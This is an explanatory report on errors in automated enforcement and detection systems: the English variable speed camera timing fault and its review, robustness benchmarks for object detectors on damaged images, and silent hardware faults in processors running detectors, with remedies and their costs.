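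Without a recording from the time of the alleged offence, a driver has little means of disputing the limit. Road Safety Support's *Driver who challenged M25 speeding offence found guilty* (2023) describes the case of Edward Stimpson, whom a HADECS3X camera recorded at 63 mph where the limit was 50. He told the court that the sign had displayed 70, and offered a video he had made some weeks after the offence. An expert pointed out that the video showed a different gantry with no enforcement camera, and that a sign's display on another day was irrelevant. Stimpson lost and had to pay £1,289 in total. Nothing suggests that the timing fault affected his case, but an innocent driver with only a later video would have faced the same objection.

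National Highways took until 10 September to inform the Department for Transport. Ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national. On 17 October, 265 days after the first warning, National Highways told its supplier to stop sending data from the variable cameras to the police. If the errors continued at their average rate of about 1.5 a day, about 400 occurred during those 265 days.

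National Highways announced the problem publicly in December, in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). The affected cameras had produced about 6 million activations since 2021, so the 2,650 wrongful ones were about one in 2,260, or 0.04%. Police do not act on every activation, and the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the number of drivers affected is "considerably lower", in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). National Highways extended its search back to 2019 to check for earlier errors.

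The government promised to refund fines, remove penalty points and correct wrongful prosecutions. Drivers can also claim for other losses, such as the cost of losing a licence, if they have evidence. Lord Burnett of Maldon objected in the debate that insurers may not explain why a premium has gone up. Lord Hendy suggested that a driver could compare one year's premium with the next.

The National Police Chiefs' Council told all affected forces to cancel cases in progress, even where the fault had played no part, so correct penalties were cancelled too. According to Lightwood, forces cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. They therefore dropped several times as many cases as there were known errors.

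### What the 2026 review found

The government published Westall's review on 17 November 2026. Westall is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, so the review was independent of National Highways but not of the department that oversees it. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the review's criticisms, including "limited use of data and evidence", wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem, and "voices not heard". Westall counted ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. National Highways has accepted her recommendations.

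Ministers announced an approved solution to the fault in December 2025, but Ames (2026) reported in *Speed camera go-slow continues* that it was still not in place ten months later. Further testing had meanwhile found a second potential fault from the same 2019 upgrade. National Highways calculated that the circumstances that would cause it had a probability of no more than 0.1%, and it had no evidence that enforcement had been affected.

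On the day the review appeared, the government announced that the Home Office was revoking the system's type approval. Type approval makes it easier to use a camera's data as evidence in court. The Home Office had concluded that nobody could fix the issues to its satisfaction within a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026). National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, and relies on extra patrols and other cameras at the affected sites.

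The roads minister, Justin Madders, said ministers would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. No camera could meet that standard if a court applied it literally. The second fault is a better reason for the decision because it suggests the original testing missed more than one problem with how the cameras activate.

### Why the same error repeats

Engineers distinguish random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which recur whenever the same conditions do. A plate reader may misread a plate because of glare and read it correctly an hour later. The New York map caused the same error every time a bus passed a car in one of the gaps.

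Repetition makes a systematic error look convincing. Suppose that 1% of tickets were wrong at random. The chance that all ten of a driver's tickets were wrong would then be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, and a reviewer would reasonably conclude that the driver was a habitual offender. But if all ten tickets were based on the same faulty map, they are no stronger evidence than one ticket. For the same reason, a second bus can't confirm the first one's results if both use that map, and a second speed camera can't confirm the first one's if both run the same software.

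Systematic errors are easier to correct once someone finds the cause. The MTA could identify the wrongful fines by route, place and date, and cancel them together. Random misreads like those in Roseville have no common feature, so someone has to compare each photograph with its reading.

In England, testing each device separately was not enough to find the cause. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* contains calibration certificates for HADECS3X cameras on the M4 and M5 from 2021/22 to 2025/26, most of the period in which the fault was active. Calibration normally checks whether a camera measures speed accurately, and nobody has suggested that these cameras measured it inaccurately. Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the trouble came from "the interaction of two systems".

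The division of work made it less likely that anyone would compare the limit recorded by the camera with the one shown on the sign. National Highways controls the signs, but the cameras send their evidence "directly, securely and exclusively" to the police, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. A police reviewer who sees a photograph of a car, a measured speed of 49 and a recorded limit of 40 has evidence that looks consistent. Only the sign's record, or a picture of the sign from the same moment, could show that the limit was 50.

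### Checks that would reveal these faults

Comparing a sign with a camera first requires that both record time from synchronised clocks. Such clocks would have made the 17-second delay measurable, though they would not have removed it. Software could then look up what the sign displayed when each car passed, and in the seconds before. National Highways says it has developed a "data check" to prevent wrongful prosecutions, and this check probably does something similar.

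A simpler rule would discard every activation in the minute after the limit changes. If the limit at a camera changed 20 times a day, the rule would suspend enforcement there for 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the day. The rule would need to use the sign's record of changes, because a camera that missed a brief change would not have recorded it.

Versioned settings would help operators correct errors and prevent them. If the operator records which versions of the map, calendar and software produced each ticket, an engineer who finds a mistake in one version can list every ticket that depended on it. The operator can also test a new version on old footage before using it, and examine every case where the result changes.

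Test drives can find mistakes that nobody would notice on a screen. In New York, staff could have parked cars in the legal gaps on East 79th Street, let a camera bus pass, and checked whether a ticket followed. In England, a test car would have had to pass a camera while an operator changed the limit and quickly changed it back. A test with one slow change might have missed the fault, and waiting for it to appear in ordinary traffic would have taken thousands of activations. The testing that uncovered the second potential fault in 2026 could in principle have taken place before the cameras went into service.

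An alarm on the number of tickets would have worked well in New York. A route in its warning period should produce no fines, so the first one would have triggered the alarm. A sudden cluster of tickets on one block could also have exposed the map error.

The English errors were too rare to show up in daily counts. The affected cameras produced about 3,400 activations a day, so one or two wrongful ones would be lost in the normal variation. National Highways could instead have sorted the activations by the time since the sign last changed. Wrongful records would have clustered in the first seconds after a change, and over several years 2,650 of them might have stood out clearly.

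## Experiments with damaged, dirty and altered camera images

The traffic cameras in New York and England took usable pictures, and the errors came from maps, calendars and clocks. A detector can also fail because the picture is poor. Dirt on the lens, a failed lamp, a bad network connection and the software that unpacks and resizes each frame all change the pixels before they reach the detector. Researchers measure these effects by altering images with known contents and checking how much accuracy a detector loses.

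### The first benchmarks

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths, to three image collections. The damage included noise, blur, snow, fog, compression and pixelation, and none of it appeared in the detectors' training images. On COCO, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN kept about half of its average precision, and the best detector they tested kept 65%. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects, Faster R-CNN kept only a third.

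In one of their examples, the detector labels a dragon as a bird, presumably because it has no category for dragons. When the researchers add snow to the same picture, it detects nothing.

The amount of pixel change was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. Fog and extra brightness alter almost every pixel but leave local patterns intact. Impulse noise replaces a few scattered pixels with wrong values, which a person can easily ignore, but it reduced accuracy far more. Someone who finds a camera's picture acceptable at a glance may therefore misjudge how well the detector will work on it.

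Michaelis and colleagues also tested real driving footage. A detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the rain score is weak evidence that the detector works well in falling rain. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, studied faults in the camera rather than the effects of weather. They listed how the lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor can fail, and simulated these failures in 130 settings. For each setting, they ran six car detectors on about 500 street photographs. Four detectors used images from one camera. The other two used images from a pair of cameras, and the researchers damaged the images from only one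 of the pair. On clean images, all six detectors had an AP between 86% and 90%.

The researchers laid pictures of dirt, scratches or raindrops over the photographs to simulate a dirty, cracked or wet lens. The ranges below cover the four single-camera detectors.

| Simulated fault | Average AP | AP with the worst overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt (36 overlays) | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Broken or scratched lens (16 overlays) | 82–87% | 60–72% |
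| Raindrops (5 overlays) | 67–74% | 21–41% |

On average, detectors seem to work well despite dirt and scratches. But a security camera may have the same crack in the same place for months, so its owner also needs to know the worst case.

### Which errors each fault tends to cause

AP combines misses and false positives in one number, so these experiments do not show which of the two increased. The table below is based mainly on how each fault changes the image.

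| Fault | What reaches the detector | Most likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, water, condensation or broken glass | Blurred patches or streaks that stay in one place | Misses behind the patch; sometimes a false positive that keeps returning |
| Poor focus | Soft edges and little fine detail | Misses of small objects; wrong categories for similar ones |
| Dead pixels | Dots or lines that never move | Few errors, unless there are many or the object is tiny |
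| Failed infrared lamp | A dark, noisy picture | Misses |
| Overexposure | White areas without detail | Misses; wrong categories if only an outline remains |
| Lost video packets | Smeared blocks or a frozen picture | Misses; false positives from smears and from objects that have already left |
| Heavy compression | Flat blocks in place of texture | Misses of small objects; wrong categories |

A smear on the glass can be especially misleading because a detector that classifies it as a person will probably do so in frame after frame, and a tracker will then report someone standing still. Condensation is harder to diagnose because it comes and goes with the temperature, so a technician who visits at noon may find a clean lens.

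Poor focus had a large effect on the detectors. When Ceccarelli and Secci replaced each pixel with the average of a 10-by-10 square, none of the six detectors had an average precision (AP) above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. Dead pixels did little harm. With 500 of them scattered over the image, the AP of the worst-affected detector fell from 88% to 84%.

Many security cameras film in black and white at night and light the scene with an infrared lamp. If the lamp fails, the camera amplifies a very weak signal, which also amplifies the noise. The drop from day to night in the driving footage gives some idea of the effect, but streets have lamps and headlights, so an unlit yard would probably be worse.

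Grey images may themselves be a problem. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, the four single-camera detectors fell below 10% AP without colour. One of the two-camera detectors failed to run on the grey images, so their file format may have contributed to the low scores. Developers can include grey images in the training data. Low contrast is another problem. *WiSE-OD* (2025), which tests detectors on infrared images, suggests that losing contrast matters more in such images because their contrast is already poor. Its images come from thermal cameras, which need no lamp, so the finding applies only loosely to ordinary security cameras.

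Overexposure removes information that no software can recover. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, lens flare, the bright spots that a strong light leaves in a picture, lowered the average precision of one single-camera detector from 89% to 57%. The two-camera detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because the other camera still had a clear view. However, severe brightness changes in one camera's images also disabled the two-camera detectors.

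One lost packet can damage many frames, because an encoder saves space by sending a complete picture only now and then and sending only the changes in between. The error stays in the picture until the next complete one arrives. At 25 frames a second, with a complete picture every two seconds, the loss can spoil up to 50 frames. A rule that requires a detection in several successive frames therefore gives little protection, because all of them may contain the same smear.

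### How current detectors compare

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, but they still lose accuracy on poor images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on damaged versions of COCO images, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the damage increased.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues also compared 59 kinds of image damage in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026). Of these, 19 follow the tradition of the 2019 benchmark, 24 come from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 imitate failures of cameras and their electronics. The imitated camera failures caused some abrupt losses that the usual artificial damage represents poorly. The researchers name packet loss as a fault but tested only single images, so their results cannot show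 how an error persists through a video.

It also found that the strength levels in such benchmarks are not comparable. The researchers measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer an image is to the original. They recorded an unchanged image as 50 decibels. Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" gave these results:

| Level | Blur from the corruption benchmark | Blur from picture-quality research |
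|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 50.0 dB |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 27.4 dB |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 21.3 dB |

The second program does not alter the image at blur level 1, so a supplier that tested with it could truthfully say that its detector is unaffected by level 1 blur. Five of the 24 distortions from picture-quality research stayed at 50 decibels at every level, so an average over the whole set would make any detector look more robust than it is.

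Open-vocabulary detectors, which accept the name of an object as text, can also lose much of their accuracy on degraded images. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak et al. (2026) shrank COCO images and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail much as a distant or low-resolution camera does. The score of the smallest version of the detector YOLO-World fell from 37.5 to 5.3, or 14% of its original value, and that of the largest fell from 47.5 to 12.6, or 27%. Detectors based on transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, generally lost less of their score than convolutional ones like YOLO-World, which start by analysing small areas of the image and combine the results.

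These losses are larger than the ones from 2019, but that does not mean detectors have become worse, because Pathak et al. tested one severe kind of damage here, while Michaelis and colleagues averaged over 15 kinds of damage at five strengths.

The general patterns from 2019 still hold. More capable models retained more of their accuracy in both studies. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) likewise finds that models trained on COCO handle changes in lighting but do worse with noise and strong blur, which destroy local detail. The older percentages are less useful because they depend on the detector, the images and the types of damage tested.

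Most of these benchmarks also damage a finished image. In a real camera, a sensor fault passes through the image processor, which may smooth it away or spread it to neighbouring pixels. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes a benchmark that damages the raw sensor data instead.

AP can also hide a failure that matters in practice, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Becker and colleagues calculated it from every detection with a score above 0.001. If blur lowered every score from around 0.7 to around 0.4 without changing the order, AP would stay the same, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer go off. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and false positives on damaged images at the threshold the system will use.

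### Different software, different detections

A detector can also produce different results from the same image file. Developers usually train it on large computers, then install it on a small processor in or near the camera, with different software. Both systems decode the compressed image, resize it, convert its colours and run the model, but not with exactly the same arithmetic. For instance, some decoders use a faster approximation that slightly shifts the pixel values.

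*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect by training detectors with one set of software and then changing one step at a time. The table gives the results for a version of Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 on COCO before any change.

| Change | AP points lost |
|---|---|
| Image decoder | 0.02 on average |
| Resizing method | 1.1 on average, 3.2 at worst |
| Colour conversion | 0.1 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | 0.1 |
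| Method of enlarging data inside the model | 1.7 |
| Rounding of sizes inside the model | 3.1 |
| Adding one pixel when calculating a box | 2.4 |
| All changes together | 10.7 |

Together, these changes lowered the detector's score by more than a quarter, although the camera, the scene and the trained model stayed the same. Not all of that loss would affect alerts. If a box that should be 20 by 20 pixels comes out one pixel wider and taller, its overlap (IoU) with the correct box is 400 ÷ 441, or 0.91. The box fails COCO's strictest test, which requires 0.95, but a guard would still receive the alert.

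A shorter number format can harm other models far more, as Robinson and colleagues showed with a naive conversion of D-FINE. Two detectors with similar accuracy in the laboratory can therefore differ widely once installed.

Resizing an image can determine whether a system sends an alert. Suppose a dark object one pixel wide appears against a light wall, and the software halves the width of the image. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the confidence scores in this example are invented.

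| | Training software | Camera software |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring pixels (wall, object) | 200 and 40 | 200 and 40 |
| Resizing method | Keeps the second pixel | Averages the two |
| Pixel after resizing | 40 | 120 |
| Score for "gun" | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.50 | Alert | No alert |

If a change of software lowers an object's score below the 0.50 threshold for reporting a gun, the camera software misses the object if it is a gun, but avoids a false positive if it is an umbrella. The same change might raise another object's score from 0.48 to 0.52, which causes a false positive if that object is not a gun. A change of software can therefore cause both kinds of error. It hardly affects a large, clear object with a score of 0.95. The objects at risk are those near the threshold, which are often small, distant or badly lit. If 5% of the guns in a test set score between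 0.50 and 0.54, and the new software lowers every score by slightly more than 0.04, recall falls by five percentage points.

The most direct safeguard is to run the same few thousand frames through both versions and list every detection that appears in only one of them. This takes some engineering time, and someone has to repeat it after each update. According to *SysNoise*, many hardware makers do not reveal how their versions of these steps work. Engineers can still find a difference this way, but they may be unable to remove it.

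Developers can also vary the software during training. *SysNoise* tests this with an image classifier, a model that names the main object in a picture. A classifier trained with one resizing method had an accuracy of 76.6% with that method and as low as 72.1% with others. Picking a method at random for each round of training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% with every method tested, and lowered it by less than half a percentage point with the original method. However, the developer has to know in advance which methods the cameras might use.

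### What the remedies cost

Developers can train a detector on altered images as well as clean ones. Michaelis and colleagues doubled the number of training images by adding a copy of each in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the detector would rely less on texture. On damaged Cityscapes images, the AP of Faster R-CNN rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its AP on clean images hardly changed. On COCO, its AP rose from 18.2 to 20.4 on damaged images but fell from 36.3 to 34.6 on clean ones.

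Even with this training, the detector did much worse on damaged images than on clean ones. Training on one kind of damage often fails to help with others, so adding artificial rain to the training images may not improve detection when there is condensation on the lens. Training on damaged images may also increase false positives, because a detector trained to find guns in blurred pictures has to rely more on the pose of the hand, which the inspector blamed for the false alert at Kenwood High School.

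A monitor leaves the detector unchanged and checks whether each image is good enough. A check like this is necessary because a camera that records nothing useful can appear to work. In a driving simulator, Ceccarelli and Secci gave a self-driving program all-black images, and it still finished some runs on straight roads because nothing was in the way. Similarly, a gun detector whose camera lens is covered will make no visible mistake until someone brings a gun.

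The detector's own confidence scores are a weak basis for a monitor, since a very poor image may produce no detections and therefore no scores. Becker and colleagues built a monitor that uses the detector's internal data to measure how far an image differs from typical clean ones. They tested how often monitors rated a random damaged image as worse than a random clean one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. With YOLOv10, their monitor was right 89% of the time for the mildest damage and 97% for the strongest, compared with 53% and 78% for the best confidence measure.

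The method did less well on images with real weather. Its results ranged from 64% to 91%, and from 72% to 97% after the researchers added artificial weather to its training. The researchers say it measures how far an image departs from normal images, not whether the detector is wrong, so it will reject some images that the detector could have handled. It may also need recalibration when the camera changes.

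False alarms are another problem. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of good frames and a camera supplies ten frames a second, it rejects 8,640 good frames a day. Operators would have to set it to report a fault only after several minutes of bad images, so it would miss short faults such as a burst of lost packets.

For a fixed camera, software can compare each new image with a stored picture of the same scene. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a monitor that uses this method to detect covered lenses. In the 103 sequences where it detected a cover, its median delay was zero frames and its longest was ten. Its main weakness was sudden changes of light, which caused false alarms in 22% of the test sequences that contained them, and in 77% when the researchers switched off the part designed to ignore such changes.

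The method is not designed to detect that someone has turned the camera, because the new view can have similar overall brightness and contrast. It also can't reliably distinguish a covered lens from a harmless object close to it. An operator could have the software check for fixed landmarks, such as a door frame or a printed test card on a wall. If the software no longer finds a landmark where it should be, the camera has moved, lost focus or lost its light. Someone would have to keep the landmarks clean and visible, and checking a landmark at one edge of the image is of little use for detecting dirt at the other edge.

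When a monitor finds that an image is unfit, the system can withhold detections from it. The consequences depend on what the camera is for. A speed camera that rejects doubtful images loses some fines, but nobody is penalised because of a bad picture. A gun detector that does the same in heavy rain leaves the entrance unwatched until the rain stops. If that happens for 200 hours a year, the camera is out of use about 2% of the time. The system also has to tell someone that it has stopped, or staff may assume that nothing has happened, as they could at Willesden Green. A message such as "camera 12 cannot see the entrance" lets a supervisor send a guard there or have the lens cleaned, but the school or station needs enough staff to do this.

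## Experiments with faults in the processor that runs the detector

If a processor fault corrupts a calculation, the detector can give a wrong result even from a clear image. Many such faults have no effect, and others crash the program. Silent faults change the output without a crash or error message, so the false positives and misses they cause look like ordinary detector mistakes.

### How silent faults arise

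A processor stores every number as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. A fault in memory changes a stored bit, so the processor later reads the wrong number. A fault in an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong result from correct inputs.

Radiation can cause either kind of fault. Neutrons from cosmic rays reach the ground and occasionally disturb a transistor. Low voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, so a circuit may pass on a result before the calculation has finished. Factory tests can miss a manufacturing defect that affects only certain calculations. Ageing can damage a chip that used to work. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's analysis in which heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors.

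A neutron usually causes a temporary fault, which spoils one calculation without damaging the chip. Defects and ageing cause permanent faults, such as a stuck bit, which always reads as 0 or always as 1. A permanent fault may cause errors only occasionally, because many affect only particular operations or values.

### One flipped bit in a 32-bit number

Many detectors calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

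value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes 0.5.

| Bit that flips | What changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | Fraction from 0 to 2⁻²³ | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | Fraction from 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | Plus to minus | −0.5 |
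| Lowest exponent bit | Exponent from 126 to 127 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | Exponent from 126 to 62 | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | Exponent from 126 to 254 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the value by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. If the value is 1.0, flipping the highest exponent bit gives infinity, which software can easily check for. If the value is 2 or more, that bit is already 1, and flipping it reduces the value to almost zero.

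### From a wrong number to a wrong box

Each layer of a detector multiplies values from the previous layer by weights, which are numbers the model learned in training, and adds the products. A typical convolutional layer calculates each new value from a 3-by-3 patch of old ones. If one value in an early layer becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, it therefore affects nine positions in the next layer, 25 in the one after, and 441 after ten such layers. At each position, the huge number can outweigh all the correct ones.

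At the end, the detector usually converts its results into scores with a function that turns large positive numbers into 1 and large negative numbers into 0. An error that produces such a number can therefore give empty pavement a box with a score near 1, or lower a real person's score to 0 so that the box disappears. If the error raises the score of the wrong category, the detector reports a real object as something else. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes, can then cause further misses by deleting a correct box with a score of 0.7 that overlaps a spurious box with a score of 1.

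Most flips don't change the detector's result. Of the 32 bits in each number, 23 are in the fraction, and flipping one of those changes the number by at most half. Many layers replace every negative number with zero, so a flip that makes a negative number more negative has no effect. Other layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. A small change that reaches the final score changes the result only if the score was already close to the threshold.

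### Detectors in a neutron beam

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues ran detectors on two types of graphics processor (GPU) in neutron beams at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beams were at least a hundred million times as intense as natural neutron radiation at sea level, and the tests correspond to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. The researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 runs, so that two errors would rarely occur in the same run.

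Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every test. The researchers called a silent error critical if it changed the detections, and tolerable if it changed the underlying numbers but not the detections. They also tested the effect of error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit.

| Detector | Critical share of silent errors, no error correction | Critical share with error correction |
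|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit numbers | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit numbers | Not tested | 27% |

The proportion of errors that were critical rose because error correction removed mainly tolerable errors. Many of the critical errors came from arithmetic and control circuits, which error correction does not protect.

The effect on the number of critical errors is less clear. The paper reports that error correction lowers YOLOv1's rate of silent errors by 21%. For every 100 silent errors without it, 8 of them critical, there would then be 79 with it, 48 of them critical. Error correction has no obvious way to cause this sixfold increase in critical errors. If the rate instead fell to 21% of its original value, there would be about 13 critical errors, which fits better with the researchers' conclusion that error correction does not reduce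 them.

A single neutron often corrupted many values at once. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32, and a fault in the circuit that coordinates a group can corrupt all 32. To imitate such faults, the researchers injected more than 35,000 faults through software. In YOLOv3 with 32-bit numbers, replacing a result with a random value throughout a group caused critical errors in 50.1% of trials. Replacing it with zero changed the output in 4.0% of trials, and flipping a single bit changed it in 2.9%.

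A mixture of all the fault types caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips alone, and came close to the beam results. But the researchers injected these faults only into frames in which the beam had already caused a critical error, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary footage.

### Counting affected images

Beam tests show how radiation affects a whole chip but not which bit it flips. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) selected bits at random and made 50,000 single-bit flips in the weights and in the intermediate values of three detectors. They used 1,000 images from each of several collections, and each flip lasted for one image.

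To measure how often a fault matters, the researchers calculated the share of images in which a flip changed the number of false positives or misses. They chose this over average precision (AP), the usual accuracy score, because AP ranks boxes from all the images together, so a few badly affected images can dominate it. They separately counted cases that produced infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result, because software can detect them.

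The two measures, average precision (AP) and the share of images affected, gave very different results. Bit flips in the weights of YOLOv3 lowered its AP on a set of street scenes from 89.4% to 34.4%, but in the researchers' example the detections changed in only 3.2% of the images. Those images contained many false boxes with scores near 1, which put them at the top of the ranking used to calculate AP. For Faster R-CNN, AP fell by at most about 0.8 points, yet flips in the weights affected 1.5–1.8% of images. Across all three detectors, the share of images affected was 0.4–1.8% for flips in intermediate values and 1.5–4.2% for flips in weights.

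The next table shows how badly the affected COCO images changed, on average.

| | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra false positives, flip in an intermediate value | 333 | 33 | 0 |
| Extra false positives, flip in a weight | 198 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct detections lost, flip in an intermediate value | 42% | 16% | 25% |
| Correct detections lost, flip in a weight | 23% | 4% | 10% |

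A security system could easily reject a frame that suddenly contains 333 extra objects. Faster R-CNN's errors would be harder to notice, because a frame with one person missing looks like any other frame. The faults rarely changed only an object's category, so they are more likely to add or remove a box than to make the detector label an umbrella as a gun.

Flips in fraction bits had no relevant effect. In the weights, almost all the damage came from flips in the highest exponent bit. That bit is one of 32, or 3.1%, which is close to the 3.2% of images that changed in the YOLOv3 example.

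The percentages apply only once a flip has occurred, so they are not estimates of how often a detector will fail in use. The measure also makes no distinction between one extra box and hundreds, and it includes flips that happen to correct a mistake.

To study permanent faults, Qutub and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on 126 frames of driving video, about four seconds, with one bit stuck at a time. They called a false object persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 successive frames. After adjusting for bits they had not tested, they estimated that 1.8% of stuck bits in intermediate values and 3% of those in weights would cause a persistent false object. When the highest exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, the probability was 96%, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the image on average. Requiring an object to be detected in several successive frames would filter out errors from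 a temporary bit flip, but not these persistent false objects.

### Newer detectors and more realistic faults

*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same Intel group, compared two transformer-based detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, with the convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and SSD in about 3.3 million runs. A single bit flip could still fill a picture with objects that weren't there, but the transformers were generally more resistant. Without protection, flips caused faulty detections in up to about 6% of runs.

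That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the researchers counted only flips in the nine sign and exponent bits. If flips in the 23 fraction bits have no effect, a rate of 6% for flips in those nine bits corresponds to about 1.7% for flips across all 32.

Real faults may not resemble single random bit flips. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Their 63 small test programs performed the kinds of arithmetic that neural networks use. Among 600 million wrong values, 51% were zeros, 48% were other valid numbers, and only 1% were infinity or "not a number". Fewer than 40% of the valid numbers with flipped bits had just one flipped bit. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits.

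Random single flips exaggerate the share of enormous values compared with this pattern, but understate how many values a fault can corrupt. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks. The beam researchers found that one group of zeros rarely changes a detection, but this does not show what happens when half of a block's results are zero. Tung and colleagues did not run a detector, so their study does not answer this either.

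### Silent faults in data centres

The best field evidence comes from companies with very large numbers of processors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Facebook, reported that radiation was not the only cause of silent errors and that some of the errors could be reproduced. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a finding by Meta, Facebook's parent company, that silent errors affected about one machine in 1,000.

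Errors can be infrequent even on a defective chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing for processors already known to be faulty, or about one every 51 days.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published two studies of GPUs it uses to train language models. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 silent errors on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the errors led to a visible failure. All 13 GPUs had permanent faults, but the errors did not appear every time the same calculation ran. On one GPU, the researchers repeated a faulty multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of two in a billion.

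Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Testing before use had caught only 25% of the faults, and about 40% appeared around a year after installation. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and error-correction counts looked normal. Some of the GPUs made mistakes only when the input numbers were within a certain range. A camera processor with such a fault might work correctly by day and make mistakes at night, when darker images produce different numbers.

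### Tesla's recall of October 2021

In one documented case outside the laboratory, faulty software rather than a flipped bit caused a fault in a driving system, not a system for reviewing footage. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of drivers testing its driver-assistance features. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update introduced a communication fault between two chips in the car.

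The fault was a lost connection that occurred when the car left a standby mode in which one of the chips had been in sleep mode. It could make the video-analysis neural networks on that chip run less consistently than expected. When other vehicles were nearby, the system could then detect "negative object velocity", which led to false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

Tesla does not explain how irregular operation produced wrong speeds, but a mistake in the order or timing of frames could cause them. For example, a car ahead that is 30 metres away in one frame and 30.5 metres away a tenth of a second later is moving away at 5 metres per second. If the software processes the two frames in the wrong order, the car seems to be approaching at that speed, even though both distances are correct. Similar timing errors in a security system could make a tracker miscalculate how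 long someone has been standing on a platform.

Drivers reported the false alarms the next morning. Within hours, Tesla withdrew the update and either turned off the warnings and emergency braking on affected cars or restored older software. Engineers reproduced the fault by that evening and began sending a correction on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles according to Tesla's report, or 11,728 according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

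This fault was much easier to find than most silent ones because drivers could hardly overlook a car that braked for no reason, and because the fault followed a particular sequence of events that engineers could repeat. A test that always began with both chips awake would have missed it.

### What each protection catches and costs

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
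| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits in the memory it covers | Arithmetic errors; some larger memory errors | Typically eight extra bits for every 64 |
| Limits on internal values | Enormous values, infinity, "not a number" | Zeros and wrong values within the normal range | A comparison for each protected value |
| Duplicate computation | Almost any error that differs between the two runs | Identical errors in both runs | Twice the computing; three times to correct errors by majority |
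| Periodic self-tests | Permanent faults that the test happens to trigger | Temporary faults; faults that need other inputs | Some processor time, or hours out of service for a thorough test |

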